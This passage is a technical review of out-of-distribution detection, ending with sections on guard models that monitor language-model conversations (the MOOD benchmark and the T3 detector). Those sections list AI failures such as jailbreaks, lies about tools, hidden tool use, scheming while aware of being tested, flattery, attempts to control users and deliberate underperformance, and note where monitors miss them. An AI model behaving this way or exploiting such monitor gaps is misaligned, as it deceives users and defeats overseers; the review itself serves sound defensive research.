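One response is to show the network outliers during training. Li and colleagues tested outlier exposure, which penalises the network for favouring any label for an outlier. Detection improved on most test sets, but accuracy on familiar classes under covariate shift, such as blurred or noisy pictures, fell by more than 10%. A network trained to be unsure about outliers can also become unsure about unusual pictures of familiar classes. Other methods that train on outliers, including Ming's POEM, may have the same problem, but the experiment used the standard method and doesn't show that POEM loses accuracy in this way.

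Another response is to add a class for "anything else". The researchers trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as OOD, since they resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Bayes' rule shows why the problem is so stubborn. Leaving out a constant, the probability they want is

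P(OOD | x) ∝ p(x | OOD) / p(x),

where p(x) is the density of familiar data. A perfect model of familiar data would supply only the denominator. The numerator depends on what the unknown inputs look like. Li and colleagues call for methods that estimate the whole ratio, but they do not offer one that works without assumptions about the unknown. Their argument shows that current detectors come with no general guarantee. It doesn't show that distance and confidence are useless as proxies, and they acknowledge that such detectors sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks.

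### How far the objection reaches

The objection applies directly to the nearest-neighbour detector, which can only measure distances in the embedding it is given. It also applies to CIDER, even though that method changes the training. CIDER would push cats further from airplanes and trucks, but without a label for dogs, nothing in the training would specifically push dogs away from cats. The experiments used Gaussian distances rather than either of these methods, so this is an inference from the argument.

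MCM is less exposed to this problem because CLIP learned from captions that mention far more than the classes of any one task. Its embedding can distinguish a dog from a cat even if only "cat" is on the list of class names. But MCM's score depends only on the gaps between the image's similarities to the listed names, so a dog could pass as a cat if the other names were "airplane" and "truck". Richer embeddings help with missing information, but the score is still not a probability that the image is OOD.

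Li and colleagues grant that broad pretraining generally helps. On ImageNet-OOD, the energy score had an FPR95 of 77.8% with an ordinary ResNet-50, 63.1% with a large CLIP model and 46.9% with ViT-G/14 DINOv2. They also found that AUROC jumped among models whose pretraining data included the larger ImageNet, the source of the OOD images. Pretraining may therefore help most when the pretraining data already covers the "unknown" classes. That is fine for restricting a system to a list of classes, but less reassuring when the system must detect a disease absent from all training data.

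### A split that reversed the result

Benchmarks can also make a detector look worse than it is. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports an AUROC of 32.6% for a detector tested on scanned documents. A result so far below 50% means that the detector generally ranked the supposedly unfamiliar documents as more familiar than the ID ones. This ranking was right, because the OOD class was memos, which were in the model's training data and among the examples that defined "familiar" for the detector.

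Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the model, and AUROC rose to 91.1%. The mistake had affected standard methods too, and their AUROC rose from 63.4% to 92.4% for a nearest-neighbour score and from 55.5% to 93.7% for a Gaussian distance. The error is easy to make because a class that resembles the others seems ideal for a near-OOD test, and the quickest way to find one is to relabel a class already in the dataset.

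The flaw does not seem widespread. Balachandran's check for it raised a warning on only one of 24 standard benchmark pairs, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, and the paper attributes the warning to the difficulty of that pair. Other contamination is better established. Balachandran cites 2023 work by Bitterwolf and colleagues, who found that more than half the images in some widely used OOD test sets for ImageNet contained objects from ID classes.

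Repairing the split did not remove the gap that Li and colleagues describe. A classifier with labelled OOD examples could detect the signal almost perfectly in most of the 19 clean settings, with AUROC ranging from 87% to 100% across all of them. No detector without such labels closed the gap.

### No method wins everywhere

Even on sound benchmarks, the best detector for one model may be a poor choice for another. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores on four image datasets, using both vision transformers and convolutional networks, an older design for image models. It grouped the OOD data as near, mid or far by its distance from the ID data in CLIP's embedding space.

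With convolutional networks, the energy score and the largest raw output did best on near-OOD data. As the data became less similar to the training data, scores based on the geometry of the embeddings did best. With fine-tuned vision transformers, the leading methods often measured how much of an embedding was lost when they reconstructed it from the main directions of the training data. The best score also varies across Ming's results. A Gaussian distance on CLIP's image embeddings beat MCM on Waterbirds, but on ImageNet-1k its AUROC was 73.14% against MCM's 90.77%. On documents, nearest-neighbour scores consistently beat the energy score, a result Ming contrasts with earlier findings on vision-language models.

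The comparison does not include MCM among its 22 scores, and it leaves out supervised contrastive training, which the nearest-neighbour detector relied on for its best results. But the pattern agrees with earlier work that Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite. In that work, researchers tested 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet models that shared an architecture and differed only in how they were trained, and no detector was best for all of the models.

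Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to use the arrangement of a new model's training embeddings to predict which scores would suit it, without any OOD data. They fitted the predictor on one family of convolutional networks and applied it to another. The predictor's shortlists reduced the average shortfall from the best available detector by 55% to 80% compared with always using the strongest single score. But on 47 ImageNet models and on fine-tuned vision transformers, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well.

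## What a detector adds when a model is deployed

When an input's score falls below the threshold, a deployed system has to use a fallback, such as declining to answer, blocking the request or sending the case to a person.

In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) give the example of a language model for summarising news articles that receives a cooking recipe. They suggest telling the user that the system can't produce an output. Without a detector, the model writes something anyway. They cite a summariser trained on BBC articles that often wrote "All images are copyrighted" when given CNN articles.

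Detectors for text also have to combine many embeddings, because a language model produces one for each token (a word or part of a word). Averaging them can hide what is unusual. Suppose familiar texts have tokens at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and unfamiliar texts have them at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both average to (0, 0). AP-OOD instead learns which tokens to weight most. On a news summariser, its average FPR95 was 4.67%, compared with 39.69% for a Gaussian distance on averaged embeddings and 60.56% for a nearest-neighbour score. On translation, AP-OOD only reduced FPR95 from 77.08% to 70.37%.

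### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a system receives a million inputs, of which 1,000 are OOD. Its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, and its FPR95 is 38.17%, the figure for MCM on ImageNet-1k. Then:

true alarms: 1,000 × (1 − 0.3817) ≈ 618

false alarms: 999,000 × 0.05 = 49,950

share of alarms that are right: 618 / (618 + 49,950) ≈ 1.2%

If a person spends one minute on each alarm, finding those 618 inputs takes about 843 hours.

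A better score would barely help at this threshold. A detector with an FPR95 of 0% would catch all 1,000 OOD inputs but still raise 49,950 false alarms, so only 2% of its alarms would be right. For half the alarms to be right with the same 618 catches, the detector would have to accept 99.94% of ID inputs, but lowering the threshold that far would let more OOD inputs through. The 2021 call by Hendrycks and colleagues for few false alarms is therefore very demanding.

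The share of alarms that are right depends heavily on how common OOD inputs are. If 100,000 of the million inputs were OOD, about 58% of alarms would be right. The number of false alarms a system can tolerate also depends on what an alarm triggers. Running a second, slower check on 5% of ordinary inputs may be practical even where refusing to answer them, or paying a doctor to read them, is not.

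### Adjusting the detector after deployment

A threshold chosen before deployment may produce more false alarms than intended. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested thresholds meant to flag 10% of ID inputs across 96 combinations of models and data. The thresholds flagged 19.4% on average because the ID data in the test sets differed slightly from the training data.

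Some detectors try to adapt without human help, by storing the inputs that look least familiar and treating them as examples of OOD data. If a batch contains no OOD inputs, such a detector stores the oddest ID inputs instead. Similar ID inputs then look more suspicious, so it stores more of them. Balachandran models the chance that the next stored example is wrong as a + bρ, where ρ is the share of stored examples that are already wrong. When b is below 1, that share settles at

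ρ = a / (1 − b).

The measured b was about 0.95, so with a = 0.045, for example, ρ would settle at 90%. When OOD inputs were rare and arrived in bursts, more than 90% of the stored "OOD" examples were actually ID, and AUROC fell by an average of 16.3 points compared with leaving the detector unchanged. Balachandran proposes a stricter rule for storing examples that prevents this collapse, but also proves that no method without labels can distinguish a harmless change in ID data from OOD inputs that resemble unusual ID ones.

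People can supply the missing labels. *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) has them label every flagged input and a random sample of accepted ones. If they check one accepted input in ten, each OOD input in the sample counts as ten. Suppose they find 50 OOD inputs among those flagged and three in the sample. The three count as 30, so the detector accepts an estimated 30 / (50 + 30), or 37.5%, of OOD inputs. ASAT uses the lowest threshold that keeps this estimate, plus a safety margin, below a set limit such as 5%. It also retrains the scoring function, whereas *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) adjusted only the threshold.

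Unlike the usual threshold, ASAT controls the number of missed OOD inputs. Yamada and colleagues report that standard detectors accepted between 32% and 91% of OOD inputs when CIFAR-10 was the ID data. But ASAT's guarantee holds only while the kind of OOD input stays the same, and the method begins by sending every input to a person. If one input in 1,000 is OOD, people would have to label about 100,000 inputs to find 100 OOD ones.

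*CHILD* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for medical images that limits human review to 5% of inputs. It selects cases just on the accepted side of an estimated boundary, where a missed disease is most likely. It stores the reviewed images and adjusts each new image's score according to which of them it resembles. Average FPR95 across four benchmarks fell from 72.63% to 60.26%. Most of the gain came from two benchmarks, and FPR95 fell by two points or less on the other two.

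Having the labels mattered more than choosing which cases to review. With randomly chosen cases and the same adjustment, average FPR95 was 62.52%. The experiment used benchmark labels in place of doctors' answers, so it doesn't include reviewers' mistakes. On a million inputs, a 5% review budget means up to 50,000 reviews, about as many as in the example above. The detector would still accept most OOD inputs at the usual threshold.

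### Adding a detector to a guard model

Developers of language models often use a guard model, a classifier that reads conversations and flags unsafe ones. Because guards learn from examples of known harms, they may miss new kinds. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests whether adding an OOD detector helps.

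Developers train guards on vast safety datasets, so failures that are new to an existing guard are hard to find. To get around this, Feng and colleagues trained their own guards on about 85,000 conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure. They call the resulting benchmark MOOD, for Misalignment Out Of Distribution. The underlying language models may have read about these failures during pretraining, but the guards had no labelled examples of them.

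The team added two detectors. One used perplexity, which measures how badly a language model trained on safe conversations predicts the words of a new one. The other used Mahalanobis distance, the standard Gaussian distance, to compare the guard's internal activity with its activity on safe conversations. The combined score is

S(x) = S_guard(x) + w · S_OOD(x),

where higher now means more suspicious. The researchers chose the largest weight w that did not reduce the guard's ability to catch familiar kinds of unsafe conversation. They then set the threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table shows the share of each kind of conversation that the monitors flagged, using guards built on Google's Gemma 2 9B model.

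| Conversations | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lies about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming while aware of being tested | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
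| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Attempts to control the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Harmless conversations in Swahili | 0.0% | 10.9% | 98.4% | 97.8% |

Feng and colleagues report that average recall, the share of unsafe conversations flagged, rose from 38.8% to 45.7% with both detectors. That average includes a set of familiar unsafe conversations, where recall was about 91% either way. Average recall on the seven new kinds alone rose from 31.3% to 39.2%.

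This improvement is real but modest. Suppose 1,000 conversations in a million contain equal numbers of each of these failures, and the rest are familiar and safe. The detectors increase the number of failures caught from about 313 to 392, with 9,990 false alarms, so fewer than 4% of alarms are correct.

Adding detectors can still take less compute than using a larger guard. With Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, a guard with 1.5 billion parameters and both detectors averaged 36.7% recall, slightly above the 36.0% for a guard with 32 billion parameters and no detector. The benefit was less consistent with Gemma. Adding both detectors to the largest Gemma guard raised recall by only 0.4 percentage points, a small gain that the researchers suspect may reflect poor training settings.

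Lies about tools may be hard to catch because only a few words in the conversation are unusual. Perplexity averages over every word, so the signal gets diluted, as it does when a detector averages embeddings. A method like AP-OOD might help, but Feng and colleagues did not test one.

They also tested the alternative of training guards on more kinds of failure. For each failure, they compared one guard trained on the other six with six guards each trained on one of those six, counting a conversation as caught if any of the six guards flagged it. Broader training helped with some new failures, but not reliably. With the smallest Gemma model, the broadly trained guard caught 22.7% of conversations with hidden tool use, compared with 7.5% for the six guards together, but it caught 8.0% of those with lies about tools, compared with 16.7%.

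### Treating harmful text as unfamiliar

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, go further and replace the guard with an OOD detector. Their method, T3, learns only from safe text, mostly instructions that people might give an assistant, and treats harmful text as OOD. T3 embeds each text with three models and, from each embedding, computes four features that describe the text's position relative to its neighbours. It then measures how unusual the 12 features are compared with those of safe text.

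The table compares AUROC for two versions of T3, a baseline labelled CIDER, and the guard model DuoGuard. CivilComments contains online comments, AdvBench contains direct harmful requests, and XSTest contains harmless and harmful prompts with similar wording.

| Method | CivilComments | AdvBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| T3 with a one-class classifier | 96.8% | 95.8% | 58.0% |
| T3 with a Gaussian mixture | 92.5% | 96.8% | 67.9% |
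| "CIDER" | 73.9% | 29.6% | 33.5% |
| DuoGuard | 87.9% | 82.4% | 84.2% |

The "CIDER" results provide little evidence about CIDER itself, which trains a network to pull each class together and push different classes apart. Ganguly and colleagues describe no such training. Their baseline measures the distance from a new text to its five nearest neighbours among safe texts, using fixed embeddings from one general-purpose model, and they cite the MCM paper for it. They had no obvious way to use the original method, since it needs class labels and their safe text had none.

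The baseline's AUROC on AdvBench was 29.6%, which means it usually scored harmful requests as more familiar than safe ones. A plainly worded request for something dangerous can closely resemble an ordinary instruction.

Ganguly and colleagues define FPR95 as the share of safe prompts flagged when the threshold catches 95% of harmful ones. This is the reverse of Ming's definition, but their numbers seem to follow Ming's. On OR-Bench, a test with 600 harmful and 1,500 safe prompts, one version of T3 has an FPR95 of 22.17%. That matches 133 of the 600 harmful prompts, but no whole number of the 1,500 safe ones. If the other figures work the same way, the paper's claim of up to 40 times fewer false alarms is about missed harmful prompts, at a threshold that flags 5% of safe ones. AUROC is the same under either definition.

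### What T3 may be detecting

T3 may look stronger in the experiments than it would be in use, because two of its four neighbourhood features depend on the other texts in the test batch. T3 draws a ball around each text, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour in the batch, and checks whether any safe reference texts fall inside. If the batch contains hundreds of similar harmful requests, the balls are small and probably contain no safe texts. A single harmful request among ordinary ones would have a larger ball, which could contain safe texts and make the request look normal. Without these two features, T3's FPR95 rose from about 1–2% to 20–35% in the team's own tests. The researchers did run T3 inside a working language-model server, but they were measuring speed, and found that it slowed generation by 6% or less.

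Second, the safe and harmful texts often came from different sources. In the CivilComments test, the safe examples were mostly instructions to an assistant and the harmful ones were online comments. A detector could do well by telling comments from instructions, and the test included no harmless comments to expose this. T3's much weaker result on XSTest fits this explanation, because the harmful prompts there look like ordinary questions. DuoGuard, which was trained on examples of harm, did far better on them.

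Differences in source can't explain all of T3's results. On OR-Bench, where the safe and harmful prompts came from the same benchmark, T3's better version had an AUROC of 93.4%, about the same as DuoGuard's 93.1%. T3 also had an AUROC of 98% on harmful requests that an attack method had disguised as students' questions, though such requests may share a recognisable style. On pairs of preferred and rejected replies from a single dataset, no method did much better than chance. Ganguly and colleagues attribute this to the preferred replies, many of which also contained toxic language. T3 therefore seems able to detect some harmful content, but probably less well than its results on comments and direct attacks suggest.

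### Unfamiliar is not the same as harmful

The difference between an OOD input and a dangerous one is clearest in MOOD, where the guard with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations in Swahili but only 1.8% of conversations containing insecure code. Even a perfect estimate of the probability that an input is OOD, which Li and colleagues argue detectors should provide, would not show whether the input is dangerous.

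Developers can remove some of these false alarms with little extra data. When Feng and colleagues added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's training data, the share of such conversations it flagged fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, and average recall on unsafe conversations stayed at 44.8%. But someone first has to review the flagged conversations and recognise that they are harmless, and users will keep using the model in new harmless ways.

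A model can also misbehave on familiar inputs. Three of MOOD's test sets, on scheming, flattery and control, pair ordinary prompts with bad replies. A detector that read only the prompts would find nothing unusual to flag, so MOOD's monitors also read the replies. Even then, they may miss a model that deliberately does worse work than it could, because its code might look ordinary. Noticing the problem would require comparing that code with the model's best work.
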